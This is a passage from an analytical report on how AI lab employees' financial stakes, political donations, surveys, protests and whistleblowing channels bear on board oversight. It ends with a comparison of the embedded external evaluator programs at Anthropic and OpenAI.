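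Suppose colleagues are planning a walkout over safety, and Ana and Ben both think it has a 10 percent chance of causing that fall. The expected loss is about $700,000 for Ana and $180,000 for Ben, so Ana has much more reason to hope the walkout never happens. The difference matters less to whether either of them joins, because one more person barely changes the odds of a fall.

### Whether a fortune makes people speak up

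Ben can also afford to lose his job, which may matter more than the share price. But the people who have sold the most are not necessarily the freest. Someone who owned $200 million of OpenAI stock in October 2025 could sell $30 million of it and would still hold $170 million. Cash also makes it easier to leave without saying anything.

OpenAI's two-year rule created something close to an experiment on this question. Employees with 25-month-old shares in October 2025 could sell up to $30 million worth, while those with 23-month-old shares had to wait for a later sale. The two groups should otherwise have been very similar. If the first group was much more likely to criticize the company or resign over safety in the following months, money was probably the reason. Only OpenAI has the records to check this, and too few people may have spoken up to show a difference.

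### Pledges to give shares away

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to Lichtenberg's article on the company's share structure. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that employees had also pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which Anthropic had promised to match.

A pledge makes greed a less likely explanation for what these people do, but it doesn't remove their financial stake. A founder with $10 billion of stock who gives away 80 percent still keeps $2 billion. If the share price halves before the gift, the founder loses $1 billion and the charities lose $4 billion. A founder who cares a lot about those charities may want a high share price as much as a selfish owner would. Nonprofits that expect the money have a similar interest, which could discourage any that work on AI safety from criticizing Anthropic.

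Whether the donor still owns the shares also matters. Many OpenAI employees have moved stock into donor-advised funds, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. A gift to such a fund is irrevocable, unlike a promise to give, but the donor can still recommend which charities receive the money. Once the shares are in the fund, a fall in their price can't make the donor poorer.

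### Greg Brockman and Leading the Future

In 2025, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates. Gizmodo reported that the couple gave another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports Donald Trump.

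Leading the Future says it supports federal rules on AI and opposes only policies that would stifle innovation. Its main target in early 2026 was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote a state law with safety and reporting requirements for the largest AI developers. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that the network spent about $8.2 million against his campaign for Congress, and that groups that favored safeguards spent more than $19 million for him. Bores narrowly lost his primary in June.

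Employees were unhappy about OpenAI's links to the committee. At a tense meeting in May, they pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the relationship, according to an employee in Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On June 1, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon previewed a public statement for staff, according to Lovely's *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (2026), which is based on internal Slack messages. In the statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said that it had not given money to any super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI".

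Transformer found reasons to doubt that the separation was complete. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future. Nathan Leamer, who runs its affiliate Build American AI, wrote in May that OpenAI was one of four entities funding his project, and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future denied ever receiving money from OpenAI. OpenAI said that Lehane was no longer involved and that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his group, so he may have meant Brockman's money when he named OpenAI.

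About ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the committee kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had "no plans to donate more at this time". According to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, he never announced this publicly, and it became known only when The New York Times reported the message on September 30.

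### Whether employees forced the reversal

The order of events suggests that "forced", the word in Lovely's title, is too strong:

- **February 2026:** Leading the Future says the second $25 million will arrive by the end of March. It doesn't.
- **May:** Staff confront Lehane. Brockman says in an interview that he doesn't agree with all of the committee's spending decisions.
- **June:** OpenAI publishes its statement, and Brockman sends his message.
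- **July:** The press reports that employees have given more than $200,000 to a rival committee.
- **September:** More than 100 Democratic campaign staffers urge their party's leaders to reject the committee's money.

Brockman had already missed his deadline before the May meeting. Staff may have complained to him earlier, he may have had doubts himself, or the payment may just have been late. The Democrats' letter and the reports of employees' donations came after his message, so they can't have caused it, though they may have discouraged him from changing his mind.

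Other outside pressure came early enough to have had an effect. In May, WIRED revealed that Build American AI was funding a campaign to pay influencers for posts about the dangers of Chinese AI. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington quoted by Obsolete, said congressional offices routinely treated Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's. That would have been a problem for OpenAI even if every employee had been content. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*, puts more weight on the public's growing dislike of AI and data centers.

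The best evidence that employees influenced Brockman's decision is that he told them and not the public. Someone trying to placate voters or Congress would have announced it publicly, while a Slack message could only reassure people at OpenAI. He also cited the distraction to staff as a reason, although he might have stressed that to employees anyway. Most likely, employees got a commitment from someone who was already wavering. His messages to Leading the Future between February and May could show whether he had decided before staff confronted Lehane.

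Guardrails Alliance, the rival committee, credited pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI. It had an interest in claiming a victory, but its explanation fits the dates better than employee pressure alone does. The victory was limited, because Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Employees may have achieved more on OpenAI's own policy. They objected to its support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. Within weeks, OpenAI dropped that support and endorsed a much stricter bill, Transformer reported. The timing again suggests that employees had some influence, but OpenAI may have had other reasons.

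### Who gave, and to whom

Guardrails Alliance supports candidates who favor stricter safety rules. Tech workers and unions launched it in June 2026 with $5 million, according to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026), but it had reported only about $742,000 in receipts by the end of that month. Leading the Future's main committee had reported about 100 times as much.

Seven OpenAI employees gave Guardrails more than $215,000, but $200,000 of that came from the research engineer Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe. Three safety researchers, Gabriel Wu, Julie Steele and Jason Wolfe, gave $5,000 each. Wolfe had publicly welcomed OpenAI's June statement but still donated. Fearn reported that Cerón Uribe gave at least $428,000 in total, including gifts to another super PAC and three candidates. He told WIRED he feared his four years of research at OpenAI would go to waste if it didn't lead to rules that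 hold companies accountable. He had been there long enough to sell shares in October 2025, but the records don't show whether he did.

*OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026) uses federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026 to compare OpenAI and Anthropic. The article, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, also covers donations to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and was running for Congress.

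| Recipient | OpenAI employees | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 16 people, $86,000 | 45 people, $254,000 |
| Scott Wiener | 17 people, $93,000 | 34 people, about $200,000 |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC for Bores | 1 person, $200,000 | 1 person, $790,000 |
| Guardrails Alliance | 2 people, $205,000 | – |
| Public First, a committee for AI safeguards | – | 5 people, $2.2 million |

Based on Trask's rough headcounts from July, about 0.8 percent of Anthropic's staff gave to Bores, compared with 0.15 percent of OpenAI's. But Anthropic's donors were agreeing with their chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had himself given $1 million to Public First. Their gifts could reflect safety judgment, loyalty, or a belief that stricter rules would hurt Anthropic less than its rivals. Still, the five who gave to Public First, including Jan Leike, averaged $440,000, which suggests conviction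 because it is far more than anyone needs to spend to please an employer.

Donors at OpenAI opposed their company's president, though not necessarily its official policy. They had no obvious financial motive, since stricter rules could reduce the value of any shares they owned. Zhao Li, who studies corporate political activity at New York University, told Mission Local that these employees "command quite a bit of power in the labor market". That probably made it safer for them to give under their own names, so the gifts are better evidence of what they believe than of how much they would risk.

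### What donation records leave out

Wealthy people dominate these records. Cerón Uribe accounts for nearly three-quarters of the OpenAI money in the table. At Google DeepMind, one engineer, Kate Woolverton, gave $250,000 of the $320,000 or more that employees donated to federal races. An engineer with the same views but no shares to sell might have given $50 and would probably not be named, because campaigns generally have to name only donors who give more than $200.

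Many employees can't legally donate, because the labs recruit researchers from all over the world and federal law bars foreign citizens from giving money in American elections unless they are permanent residents. A researcher on a work visa could sign "Pacing the Frontier" but couldn't donate to Bores.

The records also omit donors to political nonprofits such as Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose who funds it. So employees who agree with Brockman may have given money that nobody can trace. Even a named gift may not reflect the donor's views on AI, because someone in San Francisco might support Wiener for his work on housing. More than 99 percent of OpenAI's staff don't appear among the donors to Bores or Wiener, but that is weak evidence of what they think, as is a missing signature on "Pacing the Frontier".

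## Surveys and studies of many cases

Most employees at every lab have never signed a protest letter, resigned in public or given money to a candidate. Surveys can reach these employees, but surveys of AI lab staff are rare, and most of their published questions are about the future of the technology. Researchers who compare many protests have more cases to study, but only those that somebody made public.

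### What labs have asked their own staff

Anthropic ran the most informative recent survey of a lab's employees. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compares the employees' answers with those of the US public. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults answered mostly the same questions in August. The last two rows of the table also come from that summary.

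| Finding | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Say AI cuts a suitable task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
| Think AI could handle four-fifths or more of their present job by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of their own working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
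| US economic growth in 2030 that the median person's answers imply | 5.4% | 17.1% |

About a quarter of Anthropic's staff took part, if Andrew Trask's rough July headcount of 5,567 is right. The people who replied may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI, which could explain only part of the gap. For Anthropic's whole staff to match the public's 39 percent on Nobel-level discoveries, only about 23 percent of the employees who didn't reply would have to hold that view.

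The published key findings don't cover whether employees think Anthropic develops AI safely, want a slowdown, or would feel free to report a danger. Their forecasts don't settle how they feel about AI progress, since a person who expects a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 may be thrilled or terrified. Nonresponse would also matter much more for a question about the employer, because the people most afraid to answer would be those with criticisms.

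The answers are somewhat relevant to employees' financial stake. An employee who expects the economy to grow by 17 percent in a year probably thinks Anthropic's shares are worth far more than their market price, so giving them up would feel like a larger sacrifice than outsiders would calculate.

Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64 percent feared job losses from AI and 56 percent feared becoming mentally dependent on it. The company does not appear to have published comparable figures for its staff.

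xAI has also planned to ask employees for forecasts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades the documents in which companies describe how they will manage severe risks, found that only xAI's mentioned employee surveys. These were to cover "important future developments in AI", such as gains in capability. Both companies evidently value what their employees know about the technology, and either could add a question about its own conduct at almost no expense.

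### Trust in internal reporting

No lab seems to have published figures on how many employees trust its channels for reporting danger. The closest evidence comes from interviews with current and former insiders, described in an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies*. Many interviewees did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it, and another expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".

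The risk described in that second answer would mostly be absent from lawsuits and news reports, since a dull assignment or a smaller bonus rarely leads to either. But the interviews can't show how common the expectation is, because people who agree to discuss whistleblowing with campaigners are probably warier of their employers than the average engineer.

Studies of company policies can't fill this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes questions to companies about who receives reports and whether former employees get weaker protection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75 percent for its "speak-up culture" because the company had promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. Devin Kim later claimed that xAI retaliated against him. His claim may be false, but if it is true, a grade based on written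 promises couldn't have revealed the retaliation.

Records of how employees use whistleblowing channels would be better evidence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI, then the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy, had not committed to publishing how often employees used its channels or what came of their reports. A low number of reports could mean that employees found few problems or that they did not trust the system.

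Academic interviewers have usually chosen people who were already involved in ethics or activism. *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025) draws on 44 interviews with US tech workers who had helped organize colleagues, and its researchers openly support the movement. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) covers people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies, including contractors and volunteers whom a staff survey might miss. Such studies can explain why a person acts, but estimating what share of a lab's employees would act requires a random sample.

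### Older surveys on military work

Researchers have asked AI specialists more directly about protest, but mostly before today's labs became large. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey emailed to 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. In September and October 2019, 524 of them (17 percent) completed at least part of it.

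Fifty-eight percent of the researchers surveyed strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and kill targets without a human decision. Twenty percent strongly opposed work on surveillance tools for intelligence agencies, and 6 percent strongly opposed work on military logistics. If their own organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, 31 percent said they would resign or threaten to, and 25 percent said they would speak out publicly. Most of those who opposed such work said they would avoid the project, complain to a superior and sign a petition.

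Each person saw only two of the three military uses, so the 31 percent comes from at most about 350 people and has a margin of error of roughly five percentage points. The larger problems are that the question was hypothetical and that academics were more likely than others to reply. What a professor imagines doing if their university built weapons is weak evidence of what an engineer would do with $2 million in unvested shares at stake.

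The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals in the United States about working with the Pentagon. The professionals objected more to battlefield uses than to other uses, according to a summary by Zhang and colleagues. Asking only whether people support "military AI" would therefore miss the distinction that matters most to many of them.

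In a 2023 paper, *It's about power*, David Widder and colleagues studied what ethical concerns software engineers in general have and what they do, or feel they can do, about them. Engineers' sense of what they can do matters for interpreting silence, because an engineer who thinks objecting is useless may behave exactly like one who has no objection.

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites a small British survey in which 16 percent of respondents working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of all tech workers. The survey asked about past behavior, which is usually more reliable than a prediction. But the AI group may have been tiny, and people who remember leaving on principle may forget other reasons, such as a better offer.

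Much has changed since these surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers trusted OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft more than other technology companies. All four have since been linked to Pentagon agreements that many employees opposed, while Russia's invasion of Ukraine made other employees more sympathetic to defense work. The people whose views matter most have changed too. Zhang and colleagues warned that their sample might underrepresent industry researchers who seldom publish, and the labs now employ thousands of them.

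### What successful campaigns had in common

Belfield attributed the early successes of AI activists to their shared culture and to the difficulty employers had in replacing them. The activists had attended the same conferences and absorbed the same norms. He also thought companies that sell to consumers were more vulnerable to bad publicity than those with a few large clients. He expected the activists to lose influence if universities trained many more specialists, or if newcomers did not share the older group's values.

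Belfield's point about replacement now applies to machines as well as graduates. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that AI agents at Anthropic work six times as many hours as its human employees, and that hiring for entry-level technical jobs there has fallen sharply. Top researchers can still command very high pay, but junior engineers may already have less leverage than Belfield's analysis suggests. More than half of Anthropic's respondents expect AI to be able to do most of their current work by 2030. If they are right, employees who want to use their bargaining power have a few years to do so.

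In *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022) criticized Belfield for relying on a handful of famous cases and for not convincingly explaining why some campaigns fail. They used the Collective Action in Tech archive, a public database with about 500 entries on protests by tech workers. They took the 139 entries up to 2021 that were tagged "ethics", split those that combined several actions, and sorted the resulting 150 actions by type. Of these, 73 were letters or petitions, 11 were protest strikes, and none was a strike by a majority of a company's workers.

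Boag and colleagues base their explanation of success on the labor organizer Jane McAlevey's argument that "high concession costs require high power". Bad press may get a company to make a small sacrifice, but employees who want a large one need a credible threat to disrupt its work. Such a threat usually takes a large majority of employees, though a few critical workers are sometimes enough. In 2018, for example, nine Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company needed to compete for sensitive military contracts.

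In 2017 and 2018, campaigns sometimes won with only 1 to 3 percent of a company's workers. Boag and colleagues think companies then learned to accept a few days of bad press and wait for the campaign to end. In 2019, hundreds of employees of GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects, signed a letter against its contract with the US immigration enforcement agency. More than 700 outside developers supported them, but the campaign failed.

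Later events at AI labs fit this explanation fairly well. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Sam Altman's return and threatening to leave, and he was reinstated within days. Under 1 percent of the workforce signed the 2026 letters against Pentagon contracts, which made no collective threat, and Google and OpenAI accepted the terms anyway. But investors also supported Altman's return, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of signers.

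In *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance*, Nedzhvetskaya and Tan (2024) examine why workers turn to collective action. They helped create the archive and found 25 actions involving AI among more than 300 in the tech industry from 2010 to 2020. In their account, someone identifies a harm, managers decide whether and how to deal with it, and workers act together if they reject the decision and have no better way to change it. A protest is therefore often evidence that a quieter complaint failed.

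They also classified the grounds on which workers claimed a say. Fifteen of the 25 actions involved a claim about how others would use the workers' labor, as in the letter against Project Maven. Only eight involved special knowledge of how a system worked, the ground closest to safety judgment. Only two of those eight came from a big technology company's own AI researchers, and both followed Timnit Gebru's exit from Google. The others came mostly from academics, delivery workers and people doing small online tasks for pay.

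None of the AI cases that either study describes in detail took place at OpenAI or Anthropic. The studies draw largely on publicly traded corporations with tens of thousands of employees, so their evidence may be a poor guide to a lab where staff own a large part of the company and can't easily sell their shares.

### The campaign against Google's ethics council

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an eight-person outside council to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Employees published a letter asking Google to remove her because of her record on LGBT people and immigrants. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan list 2,556 signers. If all of them worked at Alphabet, they made up about 2.5 percent of its workforce at the time. Google abolished the council on April 4, nine days after announcing it.

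Nearly every condition in these studies favored the employees. Google gave up little by conceding, because the council had no power over products and brought in no revenue. Academics and civil-society groups supported the letter, and one council member had already withdrawn. Google had also created the council partly to reassure people about its ethics, which it could hardly do while thousands of its employees were denouncing a member.

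Because so many conditions favored the same outcome, the case can't show which of them mattered. It's also debatable whether the employees won, since they had asked Google to remove one person and ended up with no council. Google could reasonably have argued that a council without prominent conservatives would represent only part of the public. The signers could reply that someone who opposed equal rights for some of the people affected by AI shouldn't advise on its ethics. Few signers were making a claim based on technical knowledge, so the number of signatures was evidence of their values, not of a danger in Google's systems.

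### Protests that leave no record

Nedzhvetskaya and Tan built the archive mainly by searching English-language news articles for words such as "petition" or "strike" within 25 words of terms such as "employee". They later accepted contributions from the public, which supplied about 5 percent of entries. Seven American corporations account for 58 percent of the actions. This concentration partly reflects news coverage, because journalists write far more about Google than about a small firm in another country.

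Quiet successes and abandoned petitions are more serious omissions. If a researcher persuades a manager to cancel a project over lunch, no newspaper reports it. Nor does anyone hear about a draft letter that six people signed before its author lost heart. An invented example shows why the missing cases matter. Suppose that employees at each of two labs start 100 campaigns:

| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
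| Managers quietly agree | 30 | 5 |
| Employees quietly give up | 40 | 65 |
| Campaign becomes public and wins | 6 | 6 |
| Campaign becomes public and loses | 24 | 24 |
| Success rate in the archive | 20% | 20% |
| Actual success rate | 36% | 11% |

The two labs look identical in the archive, although employees at Lab A succeed more than three times as often. A researcher who knows only the public cases can't tell whether 20 percent is too high or too low.

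This selection can also distort which conditions appear to lead to success. Managers are most likely to give in quietly to people they can't replace, so the archive never records the easiest wins of the employees with the most leverage. Scarce skills may therefore look less useful in the public cases than they are. Alex Turner's private petition to Jeff Dean would also have been missing if the New York Times hadn't learned of it.

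Boag and colleagues acknowledge that they had to guess at organizers' strategies from outside and that many entries don't include the number of participants. The archive also records individual actions, whereas a campaign can last for years and a victory can be temporary. In 2022 they counted the campaign against Project Maven as a success, but in 2025 Google dropped the pledge that the campaign had won.

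### Private answers and public letters

Surveys and letters have seldom covered the same people at the same time, so most comparisons are loose.

| Issue | Private answers | Public action | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven | 59% of researchers backed Google's withdrawal; 9% opposed it | About 5% of Alphabet's staff signed | Yes, but the letter attracted a much smaller share |
| Autonomous weapons | 31% would resign or threaten to | A handful of known resignations over Google's 2026 Pentagon deal | Apparently not |
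| Rapid AI progress | 91% of Anthropic's respondents expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | About 10% of its staff signed "Pacing the Frontier" | On the speed of progress; the published findings don't cover a slowdown |
| Fear of reporting | Some insiders expect subtle punishment | Anonymous signatures on the "Right to Warn" letter | Yes, though both groups may be unusually critical |

The survey answer about autonomous weapons conflicts less with what happened at Google than it seems to. Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for lawful purposes, which many employees would not regard as a decision to build such weapons. The survey answer also included threats to resign, which people usually make in private. Still, if even 10 percent of Google DeepMind's staff had left over the contract, the public would almost certainly know. Employees seem much readier to say they would resign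 than to do it, so a board shouldn't treat a survey answer as a forecast of departures.

Facebook is a closer comparison because it surveyed its staff around the time of a public protest. In May 2020 the company left up a post in which President Trump wrote "when the looting starts, the shooting starts", and employees protested openly. Boag and colleagues cite internal results showing that confidence in Facebook's leaders fell from 75 to 47 percent within weeks, while pride in the company fell from 73 to 48 percent. The protesters evidently spoke for many colleagues who had said nothing in public. Facebook could see this only because it had asked the same questions before the controversy, giving it a baseline that petitions don't provide.

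## How boards can learn what employees think

Facebook's executives had figures showing that their staff were losing confidence in them, but directors usually see such figures only if executives pass them on. A lab's board is therefore badly placed to learn of the problems it most needs to know about, such as a chief executive who misleads it. If directors first learn of a problem from a petition or a public resignation, they have usually lost the chance to deal with it quietly. They have other ways to find out, which differ mostly in who can keep the information from reaching them.

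### Reporting lines

A confidential reporting line lets employees raise a problem with someone other than their manager, often anonymously. OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for all employees and contractors in March 2024, after WilmerHale's review of Altman's dismissal. OpenAI has also published its whistleblowing policy, but it appears not to have published any figures on the hotline.

Anthropic described a different route in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage severe risks. Staff could anonymously tell the "responsible scaling officer" about breaches of the policy. The officer had to update the board on substantial cases, and Anthropic promised a separate route to directors for complaints about the officer. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, was the officer, so an employee reporting another founder would have had to trust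 him to pass the report on.

US law requires the audit committee of a listed company to accept anonymous complaints from employees about its accounting, so Anthropic's directors now need their own reporting line for these complaints. They could open it to safety concerns at little expense, and have an outside firm send them every report before executives see it.

Heavy use of an internal hotline can be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied records from a large hotline provider and found that companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less in government fines. The hotline may not be the cause, since well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer laws.

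### Surveys and secret ballots

Few employees use a hotline, so a board that wants to know what most of them think has to ask. Anthropic already surveys its staff, and outside evaluators read some of the results while assessing how much AI speeds up the company's research (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A board could write its own questions about safety and leadership and have an outside firm send it the answers directly, because executives who summarize a survey can leave out whatever embarrasses them.

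Some employees won't believe that a survey is anonymous, especially on a team of six. Statisticians have a method for this problem that grew out of Stanley Warner's work in 1965. Suppose a board asks 1,000 employees whether they have seen managers ignore a serious safety problem. Each employee privately tosses a coin, answers truthfully if it lands heads, and answers "yes" if it lands tails. If *y* is the share who answer "yes" and *p* is the share who have seen such a problem, then *y* = 0.5 + 0.5*p*. If 60 percent answer "yes", *p* is about 20 percent. Nobody can treat one person's "yes" as an accusation, because it may only mean that their coin landed tails.

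The coin makes the result less precise. The margin of error is about six percentage points with 1,000 answers, but about 38 points with 25. A board could therefore use the method to learn something about a whole lab, but almost nothing about one safety team.

Employees can support or oppose a petition anonymously in a secret ballot, just as they can complain anonymously in a survey. The best evidence on how ballots differ from open signatures comes from union recognition in British Columbia. Until 1984, unions there could win recognition by collecting signed membership cards. The province then required a vote, and in 1993 it went back to cards. *Union Certification Success under Voting versus Card-Check Procedures* (Riddell, 2004) found that unions' success rate fell by about 19 percentage points under voting and rose by nearly as much after the return to cards.

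Some people had probably signed cards to please colleagues. But Riddell also found that opposition from managers was about twice as effective under the voting system. A ballot protects employees from pressure by colleagues while they vote, but it doesn't stop executives from campaigning beforehand. A board would need to hold the ballot quickly and without involving executives.

No leading lab appears to have held a staff ballot on its leadership. In OpenAI's 2023 crisis, a ballot could have asked employees separately whether they wanted Altman back, whether they wanted the directors to go, and whether they would quit. The answers to the last question would still have been unreliable. Even in a secret vote, an employee who wants a chief executive back has a reason to say they will quit, because the board will see the total.

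### People who leave and people who stay

Most companies interview people who resign, but the human-resources department usually conducts the interviews. Spain and Groysberg (2016), in *Making Exit Interviews Count*, found that most executives they asked couldn't name a specific action that had resulted from exit interviews. An independent director could do the interviews instead, with no executive or company lawyer present, before the employee signs any exit papers. At the departure rate SignalFire estimated for OpenAI, a safety group of 30 would lose five or six people a year, so one director could interview everyone who left.

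The director would also hear from departing employees who never planned to speak publicly, which would correct for much of the selection bias that makes public resignations hard to interpret. No leading lab appears to do this. The main weakness of these conversations is that the director learns about a problem only when the person who noticed it is already leaving. People may also hold back because they want a good reference or hope to sell their shares in a later tender offer. They might be franker in a second conversation six months later.

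Board safety committees could hear from current employees. OpenAI said in September 2024 that company leaders would brief its Safety and Security Committee on safety tests before major releases, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release. Although the committee has this power, it relies on briefings from the people whose work it supervises. Its members could choose a few researchers at random each quarter and meet them without their managers present. The company would also need a written rule that contacting a director is never misconduct, since Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI gave him a warning for doing so.

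Directors have a legal reason to set up such contacts. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products killed three people. Managers had received warnings, but the shareholder alleged that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. A Delaware court allowed a similar suit against Boeing's directors in 2021, after two of its planes crashed. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and the safety of their models is at least as central to their business as food safety was to Blue Bell's.

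### Employee directors and unions

Employees can also elect directors. In a German company with more than 2,000 employees, they choose half of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the top executives. A chair from the shareholders' side can normally break a tie. Employee directors see the same papers as the others and have the same duty to keep them confidential. Executives can't easily filter what these directors know, because they hear it from colleagues.

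One worry is that such directors would run the company for the staff's benefit. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) compared German companies founded just before and just after a 1994 reform, after which new stock corporations no longer had to give employees a third of board seats. It found no sign that employee directors raised wages or lowered profits, and companies that had them invested more. But shareholders' directors could always outvote the employee directors. Few German employees also hold as much equity as those at OpenAI, where an employee director might have $30 million at stake in a decision about the chief executive.

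No leading AI lab has a board seat that its staff elect. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever sat on OpenAI's old board while working there, but as founders and executives. Britain's code for listed companies lets boards assign one of their outside directors to listen to employees, a milder option that most have preferred to a director from the workforce. This is easy to set up, but employees have less reason to confide in a listener chosen by the board.

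A union collects complaints year-round, and its representatives have some legal protection when they pass them on. In *What Do Unions Do?* (1984), Freeman and Medoff applied Hirschman's ideas to American workplaces and found that union members were less likely to quit than other workers on the same pay, even though the members reported being less satisfied with their jobs. A board that recognized a union should therefore expect more criticism and fewer resignations. The criticism would come from representatives, who may care more about the issues than typical members do.

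Google has refused to voluntarily recognize the unions at DeepMind, so no leading lab has tested union recognition as a way for boards to learn what employees think. American labs can't easily set up a more management-friendly staff body instead, because federal law forbids employers from dominating or financing one that deals with them over pay or working conditions.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

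Outside evaluators mostly test models, but they can also hear from employees and tell directors things that executives have left out. Until recently, they worked from outside the labs. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it used the same API as customers, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

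After the Hugging Face breach, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that testing finished models could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every model in use, and evaluators can't check those without working inside the company.

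On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI announced pilot agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on published terms, including those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and, for Anthropic, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026).

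| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks from early December |
| Access | Offices, laptops and roughly the internal tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one unreleased; selected internal tests and records |
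| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Transluce controls the text but can't publish results on internal-only models |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

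Altman promised in September that evaluators would get employee-like access, but Transluce says its own access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the program but thought it fell short of the promise. He also thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The two companies differ most in how evaluators may talk to staff. Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. At OpenAI, Apollo can talk freely only with employees the company has approved, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms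 it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may tell readers so.

Some of these rules protect accuracy, because one researcher's account of a test may be wrong. But a worried employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved would have to reveal to the company that they had contacted an evaluator. Few will do that so soon after the October dismissals. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also told NPR that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, which would show what employees tell each other. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

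METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what evaluators can find. METR interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. It also disagreed with the company publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

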